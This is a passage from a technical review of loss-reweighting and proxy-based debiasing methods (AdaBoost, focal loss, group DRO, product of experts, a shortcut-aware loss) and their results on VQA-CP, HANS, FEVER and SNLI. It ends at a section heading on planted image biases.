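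The balancing weight is closely related to one round of AdaBoost. If a proxy is right on 95 pairs out of 100, AdaBoost would give each of the other five pairs 19 times the weight of each pair the proxy got right. The balancing weight, 0.5/p, gives the same ratio, 10 to 0.526. But AdaBoost keeps the first classifier in the final vote, while proxy weighting discards the proxy.

Object detection, in which a model finds and labels the objects in a picture, provided another reason to focus on hard examples. A detector can face as many as 100,000 background examples for every object. From the 1990s, developers periodically paused training to find false alarms and add them to the training set. This was too slow for deep networks, which need hundreds of thousands of small updates. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) moved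 the search into each update. Its method computes the loss on all of the roughly 4,000 candidate regions in two images, removes regions that overlap heavily with a higher-loss region so that one mistake does not count several times, and trains on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. On a standard test, this raised one network's mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, by 2.4 points over the usual sampling rule.

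Hard-example mining amounts to giving each example a weight of 1 or 0. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) replaced these with a smooth weight, (1 - p_m)^γ, where p_m is the probability that the model being trained gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example gets a weight of 0.01 if p_m is 0.9 and 0.81 if p_m is 0.1. With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

### Why a separate proxy matters

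A main model that relies on a text shortcut has high loss on bias-conflicting pairs, so a weight based on its own loss also emphasises them. This emphasis weakens as the model relies less on the shortcut. If the main model can use only the text and gives each label a probability of 50% on the 100 pairs above, the focal weights are all equal, and the 95 pairs move it back towards the shortcut. With γ = 1 and the weight detached, the gradients balance when the model gives the usual label a probability of 81%. That is lower than the 95% it would reach without weights, but most of the shortcut remains.

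A proxy keeps relying on the shortcut, so its weights persist after the main model has stopped relying on it. With the weight 1 - p from a calibrated, fixed proxy, the same text-only main model would settle at 50%. With the SFC, it would end up copying the proxy at 95%, as the text-only model did in the bus example. Unlike the SFC, 1 - p can keep a model from following the text pattern even before the image has had any effect.

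### Subtracting a reference model's loss

An example may have high loss because its label is wrong, or because it is so unusual that learning it would help with little else, rather than because it is difficult. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, showed that wrong labels can severely harm hard-example mining. They trained image classifiers on the tenth of each large batch that a selection rule ranked highest. On the CIFAR-10 dataset with 10% of the labels randomly reassigned, choosing the examples with the highest loss gave a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for random choice. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, the figures were 4% and 50%. Most of the examples that the high-loss rule selected had corrupted labels.

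Reducible holdout loss scores each example by subtracting the loss of a reference model, trained on separate held-out data, from the current model's loss. If the label is wrong, both models usually have a high loss, so the score is small. The score is also small if the current model has already learned the example, because its loss is low. The score is high only when the current model is wrong about something the held-out data would have taught it. This method reached 91% accuracy on the noisy CIFAR-10 data and 60% on the noisy CIFAR-100 data.

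The rule also worked on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing images from the web with naturally occurring label errors. It reached 69% accuracy in two passes over the data, while random selection needed 30 passes. The reference model was only 62% accurate. According to *No Train No Gain* (2023), the rule requires extra computation to train the reference model, run it once over the training set, and score the candidates for each batch.

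Reducible holdout loss and the SFC both compare two losses, but they treat a high loss from the second model in opposite ways. Mindermann and colleagues lower the example's priority because the high loss suggests noise, while Li and colleagues raise its weight because it suggests that the text is not enough. If the text-only proxy replaced the reference model, reducible holdout loss would select the pairs that the text explains and the main model has not yet learned. On one of the four invented pairs from the previous section, the main model is undecided and the proxy is right. That pair would score 0.69 - 0.05 = 0.64, the highest of the four, whereas its SFC of 0.07 is the lowest.

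Whether samples that the second model predicts poorly should get more or less weight depends on which model is used. A text-only proxy can't distinguish a pair that needs the image from one with a wrong label, but a reference model given both text and image could help to do so. Mindermann and colleagues also suggest training the reference model on unbiased data, to steer the main model's training towards good performance on such data. That would require a set of preference pairs free of the shortcut.

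The next table lists the formulas. L is the loss of the model being trained, L_ref is the reference model's loss, L_t is the proxy's loss, and p_t is the probability the proxy assigns to the recorded label.

| Method | Weight | Effect on a mislabelled example |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | Multiplied by e/(1 - e) when the classifier is right, then rescaled | Grows in every round in which the classifiers reject the wrong label |
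| Online hard example mining | 1 for the highest L, otherwise 0 | Selected repeatedly until the model fits the wrong label |
| Focal loss | (1 - p_m)^γ | High until the model fits the wrong label |
| Reducible holdout loss | 1 for the highest L - L_ref, otherwise 0 | Usually left out, because both losses are high |
| Balancing weight | 0.5/p_t | Very high if the text contradicts the wrong label, low if it supports it |
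| Debiased focal loss | (1 - p_t)^γ | High if the text contradicts the wrong label, low if it supports it |
| Shortcut-aware loss | L_t / (L + L_t) | About 1/2 while both models reject the wrong label, and higher if the main model starts to fit it |

The shortcut-aware loss falls between the extremes. When both models reject a wrong label with equal confidence, it doesn't increase the error's relative influence, whereas the balancing weight would. But if the main model begins to memorise the wrong label while the proxy still rejects it, the SFC rises. For example, a pair with a loss of 3.0 under both models has a weight of 0.50, which rises to 0.81 if the main model's loss falls to 0.69.

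### Worst-case training

Li and colleagues also link their method to group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the group of examples it handles worst rather than for the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues developed a practical version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The developer first divides the training data into groups. In the paper's Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and these form a separate group. Training then minimises the highest average loss of any group.

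The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it takes an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by e raised to a small constant times the example's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model with the example's gradient multiplied by the group's weight. A group with persistently high loss gains weight until the model improves on it.

The method can do better than weights based only on how rare a group is. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with a version of importance weighting that sampled every group equally often, and tuned the regularisation and stopping time of both. On Waterbirds, the method's accuracy on the worst group was 91.4%, against 88.0% for equal sampling. On the entailment dataset MultiNLI, it was 77.7%, against 64.8% for equal sampling and 66.4% for ordinary training. Equal sampling apparently overemphasised a rare group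 there at the expense of the others.

To connect the SFC to worst-case training, Li and colleagues treat each preference pair as its own group. They hypothesise that a pair's weight in the worst case depends on how badly the text predicts its label, and state that the SFC weights correlate positively with the weights that would minimise the worst-case loss. They give no proof, and the formula only partly supports the claim. The SFC rises with the proxy's loss, but it falls as the main model's loss rises, whereas worst-case training gives more weight to pairs the main model gets wrong. If the two losses are equal and the main model's then doubles, the SFC drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

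Worst-case training and the SFC rank the four invented pairs differently. If each pair were its own group, worst-case training would give the most weight to the pair that both models get wrong, because it has the highest main loss, followed by the pair on which the main model is undecided. It would give less weight to the pair that only the main model gets right. The SFC gives that pair the highest weight, 0.91, and the undecided pair the lowest, 0.07.

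The difference is also visible in the function that the weighted updates minimise, whose concave form the previous section derived. With L_t held fixed, one can write it as

L_t × log(1 + L/L_t) = the minimum over w of [w × L + L_t × (w - 1 - log w)].

The second term inside the brackets is a penalty that is zero at w = 1 and grows as w moves away from 1. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = L_t / (L + L_t), so the SFC is the weight that minimises the penalised loss. Worst-case training instead chooses the weights that maximise the loss, then trains the model to reduce the loss under those weights.

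A weaker version of the link is plausible. Suppose the only two groups are the pairs the proxy gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. A main model that relies on the shortcut does badly on the second group, and the SFC gives that group more weight than the first whenever the main model relies on the shortcut less than the proxy does. But the extra weight shrinks as the main model relies more on the shortcut. On a bias-conflicting pair where the proxy's loss is 3.0, the SFC is 0.81 if the main model is undecided and 0.50 if it matches the proxy. Group distributionally robust optimisation would instead increase the group's weight as the main model did worse on it. A weight that depended only on the proxy, such as 1 - p, would not shrink in this way.

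Even a close correlation with the best weights would not guarantee good worst-case performance. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex (has a single valley), the solution with the lowest worst-case loss also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. Neural network losses are not convex, and the same researchers constructed a non-convex example with two data points in which the best solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

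### Why weights fade in large networks

A large network can often fit every training example without trading one off against another, so the weights in all of these methods may make little difference. Byrd and Lipton tested this by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights.

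They also compared predictions on individual test images, taking a majority vote over nine random starting points for each of the 17 weightings. The weightings agreed on an image's label 82% of the time on average. Networks trained with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. The vote removes some random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the weighting affected predictions little more than the random starting point did.

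A fixed weight matters less and less once a model has fitted every example, because the model can keep lowering the loss by making all its margins larger. For an example with a large positive margin m, the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, is close to e^(-m). Multiplying it by 256 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5, which is a lot when margins are around 2 but little when they have grown to 100. Earlier theory had shown that when a linear model is trained on data that a straight boundary can separate, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples, whatever their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of how weights lose influence and extended it to weights that the model learns during training.

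Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved similar results for weights that change at every step, as the SFC's do. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) Their simplest case is a linear model with a squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only how much of each input is added. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point reachable this way fits all the examples, so training ends there under any weighting that fits them all. For instance, suppose a model with three parameters starts at (0, 0, 0) and has two training inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with a target of 1. It ends at (1, 1, 0) whether the weights are 1 to 1 or 9 to 1, although with unequal weights the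 heavier example reaches its target sooner.

The proofs apply only when the model is linear or a very wide network and training continues long enough to fit the data. The main results also require the weights to settle at positive values. For logistic losses, the result without regularisation covers only linear models. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may behave differently from very wide ones, but Byrd and Lipton found in experiments that the weights' effect also fades in ordinary networks.

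### Regularisation and early stopping

L2 regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely by penalising large parameters, which prevents margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found in their experiments that it restored part of the effect of the importance weights. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training and doesn't penalise large parameters, did not restore the effect. A residual network kept some of the effect after 1,000 passes through the training data but lost it when they removed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. They could not explain exactly how batch normalisation preserves the effect. Leaving examples out had a lasting effect even where reducing their weights did not.

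Weights have a lasting effect only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues proved, for wide networks with a squared loss, that if a regularised model still has a training loss below some small value ε, its predictions differ from those of an unweighted model by at most an amount proportional to the square root of ε.

Sagawa and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. On CelebA, a dataset of faces in which the worst group was blond men, models trained with the usual settings fitted nearly all the training images, and worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary and worst-case training. With an L2 penalty 1,000 times stronger than usual, it was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with worst-case training. With early stopping, which ends training before the model fits everything, it was 25.0% and 88.3%, respectively.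 On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping gave 66.0% with ordinary training and 77.7% with worst-case training.

Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on more realistic data in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit of reweighting depends both on how the weights affect the margins and on how well they match the training data to the target.

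### One pass over preference data

Li and colleagues train for a single pass, which is far from the conditions under which the effect of the weights fades completely. The most comparable experiment is Byrd and Lipton's fine-tuning of the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights, the proportion of predicted paraphrases took more than 100 passes to stabilise. In all of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, differently weighted models began to converge only long after they had fitted the training data perfectly. The fading effect is therefore not a strong objection to the shortcut-aware loss as Li and colleagues use it.

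The shortcut-aware loss's sample weights probably keep their effect because training is short, not because of regularisation. Li and colleagues use a weight decay of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.00001. In the usual form of AdamW, each update shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the product of the two. Over the roughly 64 updates on POVID, the shrinkage totals at most about 0.003%, too little to limit the margins.

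The benefit of the weights can therefore depend on how long the model is trained. A developer who makes many passes over a small preference dataset to get more out of it could lose that benefit, and a comparison after one pass would not reveal the loss.

These theories explain how a given weight loses its effect as margins grow, but they do not describe changes in the weights themselves. The SFC's weights become more equal when the main model's loss falls well below the proxy's, so its effect can fade within a single pass. In the example with 95 and five pairs, this raised the text pattern's share of the weighted data from 62% to 87% once the main model's loss had fallen to 0.10. The main model may have learned to use the image by then, in which case the pattern would do less harm. If it has not, later pairs push it towards the shortcut almost as strongly as they would without weights.

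## Experiments with question-only and hypothesis-only proxies

Researchers ran most of the controlled tests of proxy weighting in 2019 and 2020, on visual question answering and textual entailment. The weights depended only on the proxy, usually through 1 - p, where p is the probability the proxy gives the correct label. None of these tests used the SFC, so they are evidence for the general idea behind the shortcut-aware loss, not its formula. Several compared weighting with the product of experts, which multiplies the proxy's predictions by the main model's during training.

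### VQA-CP and HANS

Agrawal and colleagues made the VQA-CP ("changing priors") benchmark by rearranging VQA questions so that the common answers differ between training and test. Its second version, VQA-CP v2, uses the balanced data that Goyal and colleagues collected. It has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, and a question-only model scores only 15.95% on the test set. VQA-CP v2 has no validation set with a similar shift, so several research groups chose their settings on the test set. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes the two versions as the main benchmarks for bias in this field.

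HANS, which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, tests a different shortcut. In the entailment dataset MultiNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is usually entailed. HANS has 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but many of the hypotheses don't follow from the premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". A model that always answers "entailment" scores about 50% on HANS.

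### RUBi

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) added a question-only branch to a VQA model that chooses among the 3,000 most common answers. The branch outputs a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each answer. The main model's answer scores are multiplied by this mask before they are converted into probabilities to compute the loss.

Suppose most bananas in the training data are yellow. For a question about a banana's colour, the mask favours "yellow". If the banana in the picture is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. After training, the developers remove the branch and use the main model's own scores.

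The branch and the main model share an encoder, which converts the question into numbers. The branch has its own loss, and Cadene and colleagues stop that loss's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so that the encoder does not learn the shortcut from it. The main loss's gradient still flows through the mask into the branch, but in the shortcut-aware loss, detachment blocks this path.

RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%, averaged over five runs. This was 5.94 points above the best earlier method, which trained the question encoder to hide information that a question-only model could use. The improvement came from yes/no questions (42.85% to 68.65%) and number questions (12.81% to 20.28%), while accuracy on other questions stayed at 43.2%. On the ordinary VQA v2, accuracy fell from 63.10% to 61.16%.

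RUBi needed the branch's own loss with one main model but not with another. With UpDn, a widely used VQA model that attends to objects in the image, RUBi scored 44.23% with this loss and 39.47% without it, which is about what UpDn scored alone. With Cadene and colleagues' own model, removing the loss lowered the score by only about one point.

Cadene and colleagues also tested resampling without a proxy. For each question type, they drew examples so that every answer was equally common, which has the same effect as an importance weight based on the question type. This raised accuracy to 42.11%, a gain more than two fifths as large as RUBi's.

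### Reweighting, products and mixtures

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, compared four ways of using a proxy. They trained the proxy first and kept it fixed while training the main model.

The simplest method, reweighting, multiplies each example's loss by 1 - p. The earlier balancing calculation showed that this removes a shortcut when there are two labels and the proxy is calibrated, but not always when there are more than two labels.

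In a product of experts, the training loss applies to a combined prediction:

combined probability of a label ∝ main model's probability × proxy's probability.

In the earlier example, the text favours answer A by 19 to 1 and the image favours answer B by 4 to 1. The proxy already supplies the odds from the text, so the main model fits the data best by supplying only the odds from the image. When the main model is used alone after training, it therefore predicts B, as a model trained with the balancing weight would.

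Clark and colleagues justify the product by assuming conditional independence: once the label is known, the features the proxy uses give no further information about the rest of the example. Under this assumption, Bayes' rule gives

p(label | everything) ∝ p(label | the rest) × p(label | proxy's features) / p(label).

They drop the last factor, either because the labels are about equally common or because they want to remove the main model's preference for common labels.

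The assumption fails if the rest of the example contains information about when the proxy is unreliable. The main model can then learn to cancel the proxy's contribution on those examples, which biases its own predictions in the opposite direction. To avoid this, the learned mixture raises the proxy's probabilities to a power g, which the main model computes separately for each example. At g = 1 the mixture is the ordinary product, and at g = 0 the proxy has no effect.

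This freedom also lets the main model set g to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. The fourth method discourages this by adding a penalty on the entropy of the proxy's part of the mixture. That entropy is highest at g = 0, where all labels are equally likely, so the penalty pushes g up. The developer has to choose the penalty's strength.

### The Excluder test

Clark and colleagues added an artificial token to each hypothesis in MultiNLI to test the methods on shortcuts they could control. The proxy received only this token. The token was random in the test data, so a model that relied on it lost accuracy.

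In the "Indicator" version, the token indicated the correct label 80% of the time. Reweighting raised test accuracy from 69.36% to 75.44%, and the product raised it to 76.27%. Training on data with random tokens, which serves as an upper limit, gave 78.94%.

In the "Excluder" version, the token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it almost always ruled out one of the three labels. Reweighting raised accuracy from 68.06% to only 70.36%, while the product reached 77.33%. A calibrated proxy gives 3% to the label that matches the token and about 48.5% to each of the other two. The weight is therefore about 0.52 for 97% of the examples and 0.97 for the rest. After this weighting, the token still matches the correct label in less than 6% of the data. It would have to match in a third of the data to be uninformative.

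The product works because it changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size. Suppose the token rules out "entailment", the correct label is "neutral", and the main model gives all three labels equal probability. Ordinary training raises the score for "neutral" and lowers the other two equally, which teaches the model to associate the token with "not entailment". Reweighting makes the same changes at about half the strength. In the product, the proxy already lowers the combined probability of "entailment" to 3%, so training barely lowers the main model's score for that label and mostly teaches the model to tell "neutral" from "contradiction".

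Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting in general needs at least a few examples free of the bias. The Excluder data contain nearly 12,000 such examples, 3% of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, but the weight 1 - p doesn't emphasise them enough. A weight of 1/p would give them about 16 times the weight of the others and make the token uninformative, although Clark and colleagues did not test it. The SFC would do no better than 1 - p on these data. If the main model were undecided, the SFC would be 0.40 for most examples and 0.76 for the rest, so the token would still match the correct label in less than 6% of the weighted data.

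A third version, "Dependent", broke the independence assumption by adding a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. The product reached 71.85%, but when the first token was unreliable, the main model gave only 22.5% probability to the label that token indicated, while an unbiased model would give 33%. The learned mixture solved this problem and reached 75.75%, setting g to about 1.9 when the first token was reliable and to zero when it was not.

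### The choice of proxy on VQA-CP

On VQA-CP v2, Clark and colleagues obtained the following accuracies with UpDn as the main model:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.18 |
| Reweighting by 1 - p | 40.06 |
| Product of experts | 39.93 |
| Learned mixture | 48.69 |
| Learned mixture with entropy penalty | 52.05 |

The last result is optimistic because Clark and colleagues tuned the penalty on the test set, as they acknowledge. The learned mixture without the penalty had no penalty weight to tune, and its gain of 9.5 points suggests that varying g helped. The value of g was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer was the usual "2", and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was "17".

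These results do not establish that reweighting fails for visual question answering, because the proxy in this test received only the question's type, not its full text. Each of the 65 types corresponds to the first few words of a question, such as "What color is". The proxy could not learn, for instance, that most training questions of the form "Is this person skiing?" have the answer "yes".

In *LPF*, Liang, Hu and Zhu (2021) repeated the test with a proxy that reads the whole question and trains alongside the main model. With weights of 1 - p, accuracy rose from 39.49% to 51.57%. When they kept the weighting formula but used answer frequencies for each question type as the proxy, accuracy was only 40.04%, almost exactly what Clark and colleagues had found. Reweighting therefore failed in 2019 mostly because of the proxy.

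Liang and colleagues also tested focal loss, which takes p from the main model instead of a proxy. It scored 38.52%, slightly below ordinary training, which supports the argument that the weights should come from a separate model that cannot see the image. Their experiments also show that a proxy can help without a head start. However, they made 21 passes over the data, so most of their examples received weights from a well-trained proxy, unlike the pairs in Li and colleagues' single pass.

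Almost all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.21% to 87.33%. The same method scored only 79.51% on yes/no questions in the ordinary VQA v2 data. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring answers that were rare in training, which raises scores on VQA-CP. A proxy that becomes overconfident over 21 passes would push the main model toward those answers.

Stronger weighting caused a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary data. With the weight (1 - p)^5, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose further, to 55.34%, but accuracy on VQA v2 fell to 55.01%, from 63.48% without weighting. The entropy penalty had a similar drawback. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding it to the learned mixture raised accuracy by 3.2 points on VQA-CP v2 but lowered it by 6.9 points on VQA v2.

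Niu and colleagues argue that part of what a question-only model learns is useful, since the words "what color" correctly limit the answer to colours, even if they should not favour a particular colour such as yellow. They therefore keep the question-only branch after training and subtract its direct effect from the full prediction. One version kept most of the gain on VQA-CP v2, scoring 49.74%, and avoided the loss on ordinary data, scoring 63.73% on VQA v2.

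### Debiased focal loss on entailment and fact checking

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained the proxy and the main model together. They compared a product of experts with debiased focal loss, which is the (1 - p)^γ weighting described earlier, and mostly used γ = 2. Setting γ = 1 gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting.

One test used FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. The proxy received only the claim, because its wording often predicts the label. The symmetric test set pairs each claim with evidence for different labels, so the claim alone cannot predict the label. BERT's accuracy on this set rose from 56.49% to 64.02% with debiased focal loss and to 66.25% with product of experts. On the ordinary development data, debiased focal loss lowered accuracy from 85.99% to 83.07%, while product of experts raised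 it slightly to 86.46%.

The 2.2-point difference between the two methods on the symmetric set is not reliable, since it corresponds to about 16 of the set's 712 examples (*DBR*; Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The size of the gain is also uncertain. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports a smaller average improvement, from 57.9% to 61.7%, over five runs of the product with a claim-only proxy. An earlier weighting method, based on word pairs in the claim, reached the same 61.7%.

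For SNLI, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only proxy and tested on the "hard" examples, those that a separate hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. They trained both BERT and InferSent, an older and weaker model:

| Main model and method | All SNLI test examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 90.53 | 80.53 |
| BERT, debiased focal loss | 89.57 | 83.01 |
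| BERT, product of experts | 90.11 | 82.15 |
| InferSent, ordinary training | 84.24 | 68.91 |
| InferSent, debiased focal loss | 73.54 | 73.05 |
| InferSent, product of experts | 80.35 | 73.69 |

With InferSent, debiased focal loss gained 4.1 points on the hard examples but lost 10.7 overall. About a third of the test examples are hard, so accuracy on the other two thirds must have fallen by about 18 points, from roughly 92% to 74%. The product gained slightly more on the hard examples and lost much less elsewhere. Squaring 1 - p overcorrects, which probably contributed to the difference. BERT lost only about one point overall, perhaps because it could learn the task from fewer effective examples.

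Deleting examples similarly lowers overall accuracy. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, identified word patterns that strongly predict a label. For example, 85.2% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions. They compared removing training examples with such patterns to removing the same number at random. With 44% of the data left, InferSent scored 61.5% on a hard test set after targeted removal and 56.0% after random removal, against 58.9% with all the data. Its overall accuracy was 80.9% after targeted removal, 82.8% after random removal and 84.5% with all the data. Just under half of the drop in overall accuracy after targeted removal therefore came from having less data, and the rest from losing examples with useful patterns.

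### Repeated tests on HANS

For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a proxy that measured how many words the two sentences shared. With BERT as the main model, reweighting raised accuracy the most, from 62.40% to 69.19%, compared with 67.92% for the product, 64.00% for the learned mixture and 66.15% for the mixture with the penalty. Reweighting slightly lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, from 84.24% to 83.54%.

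Clark and colleagues noticed results varied widely between runs. Later experiments confirmed the gain over ordinary training but not the ranking of the methods. Over four runs, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged 69.26% with debiased focal loss and 66.31% with the product. But in *Mind the Trade-off*, the product averaged 69.2% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reused Clark and colleagues' proxy in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* and obtained 69.2% with reweighting and 71.0% with the product.

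A stronger main model helped more than any of these methods. In the same study by Liu and colleagues, RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with better pretraining, scored 80.0% on HANS with ordinary training. Newer methods have made little progress with BERT. In 2025, *DBR*, which masks words the model relies on too heavily, reached 68.6% on HANS, about the same as reweighting in 2019 but without losing accuracy on MultiNLI.

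### Shortcuts the proxy cannot see

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested whether reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut reduces its reliance on another. With a hypothesis-only proxy, BERT's accuracy on the hard part of MultiNLI rose from 77.55% to 78.92% with debiased focal loss and to 79.23% with product of experts. On HANS, accuracy went from 61.88% to 60.63% and 60.43% respectively, a change within the normal variation between runs. The proxy's input does not include the premise, so training gives no extra weight to pairs where word overlap between premise and hypothesis is misleading.

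A text-only proxy for a multimodal reward model has the same limitation. It can detect that longer answers tend to win, but not that answers naming more of the objects in the picture do, because that pattern involves the image.

Using several proxies can help, depending on how they are combined. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged the predictions of a hypothesis-only proxy and a word-overlap proxy. With this average, debiased focal loss scored 78.36% on hard MultiNLI and 69.10% on HANS, with gains close to those from each proxy alone. Liu and colleagues instead multiplied the weights from three proxies, based on word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. This lowered HANS accuracy from 63.8% to 54.6%. Training three main models, each with one proxy, and combining their predictions gave 72.5%.

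A proxy need not be limited to a known shortcut. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a copy of the main model on a small random sample, because they expected a model to learn shortcuts first. Although this proxy was given no information about word overlap, it raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.6% with reweighting and to 68.5% with product of experts. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by three to four points, because a proxy that sees the full input also learns some of the real task, and the weighting then discourages the main model from learning it.

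### Why accuracy falls on ordinary data

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues traced the drop in MultiNLI accuracy under product of experts largely to examples that the proxy could already solve. The combined prediction is correct on these examples from the start, so they give the main model little training signal. Adding the proxy back after training restored the accuracy on MultiNLI but also the poor results on HANS.

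The problem is worse when the shortcut is common. In Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning, a word-overlap proxy solved almost 80% of the training examples. Utama and colleagues tested the models on PAWS, a set of question pairs with similar words but often different meanings. Training with the product raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on pairs with the same meaning from 96.9% to 71.0%. It had partly replaced the model's tendency to answer "same" with a weaker tendency to answer "different".

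Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example at full weight but changes the training targets. The new targets are label probabilities from a model trained in the ordinary way, made more equal where the proxy is confident in the correct label. The main model therefore learns to be less certain on those examples. It scored 69.1% on HANS without losing accuracy on MultiNLI, but its accuracy on PAWS pairs with different meanings rose only to 19.8%.

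### A 2026 study on SNLI

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used a hypothesis-only proxy to train ELECTRA-small, a compact language model. Despite the title, the method reweights examples, dividing each one's loss by the 1.5th power of the proxy's confidence in its predicted label. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% under ordinary training, and the main model's predictions matched the proxy's on 45.00% of examples, down from 49.85%.

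The formula is seriously flawed because it doesn't account for whether the proxy is right. If the proxy confidently predicts "contradiction" from the word "nobody", the example gets a low weight even when the correct label is "entailment", although such bias-conflicting examples should gain weight.

The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the proxy as often as the proxy is right, but Mathew gives the proxy's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. If the first figure is correct, agreement moved away from the ideal. Mathew does not test on HANS or the standard hard set. On 150 test examples with negation and high word overlap, the weighted model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six examples. The study therefore adds little to the evidence from 2019 and 2020.

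### When reweighting matches a product of experts

The table below compares the two methods in experiments that tested both with the same proxy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' results use γ = 2, and the others use γ = 1. Adversarial SQuAD and TriviaQA-CP are reading tests in which the model selects its answer from a passage. SQuAD scores are F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

| Test | Source | No method | Reweighting | Product |
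|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Clark and colleagues | 62.40 | 69.19 | 67.92 |
| HANS | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.88 | 69.26 | 66.31 |
| SNLI hard, BERT | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 80.53 | 83.01 | 82.15 |
| FEVER symmetric | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 56.49 | 64.02 | 66.25 |
| VQA-CP v2, question types | Clark and colleagues | 39.18 | 40.06 | 39.93 |
| Excluder | Clark and colleagues | 68.06 | 70.36 | 77.33 |
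| Adversarial SQuAD | Clark and colleagues | 42.54 | 41.55 | 47.17 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | Clark and colleagues | 41.23 | 40.14 | 44.42 |

Reweighting does about as well as the product, and sometimes better, when the proxy is confident and correct on many examples and clearly wrong on enough others. The weights then differ substantially, as they do for word overlap and for the hypothesis shortcuts in SNLI. Reweighting does much worse when the proxy only narrows the choice among many answers. In the SQuAD test, the proxy picks out a likely sentence but gives every word in it the same score. The correct answer's probability is therefore low on almost every example, and nearly every weight is close to 1. The product can still use what the proxy predicts about which answers are unlikely.

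Preference pairs have only two possible labels, so ruling one out identifies the other, and the Excluder problem does not arise. While the main model is undecided, reweighting has the same effect as the product but pushes the model half as hard. If the proxy gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, the strength is 0.05 for the product and 0.025 for reweighting. At 5%, the strengths are 0.95 and 0.475. The product also doesn't help when counterexamples are scarce, as in POVID, because its push nearly vanishes on pairs that the proxy predicts confidently and correctly. For preference data, the quality of the proxy is therefore likely to matter more than the choice between the two methods, as it did on VQA-CP, where Liang and colleagues gained 11.5 points by changing only the proxy.

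## Experiments with planted image biases, where the same ratio was first used

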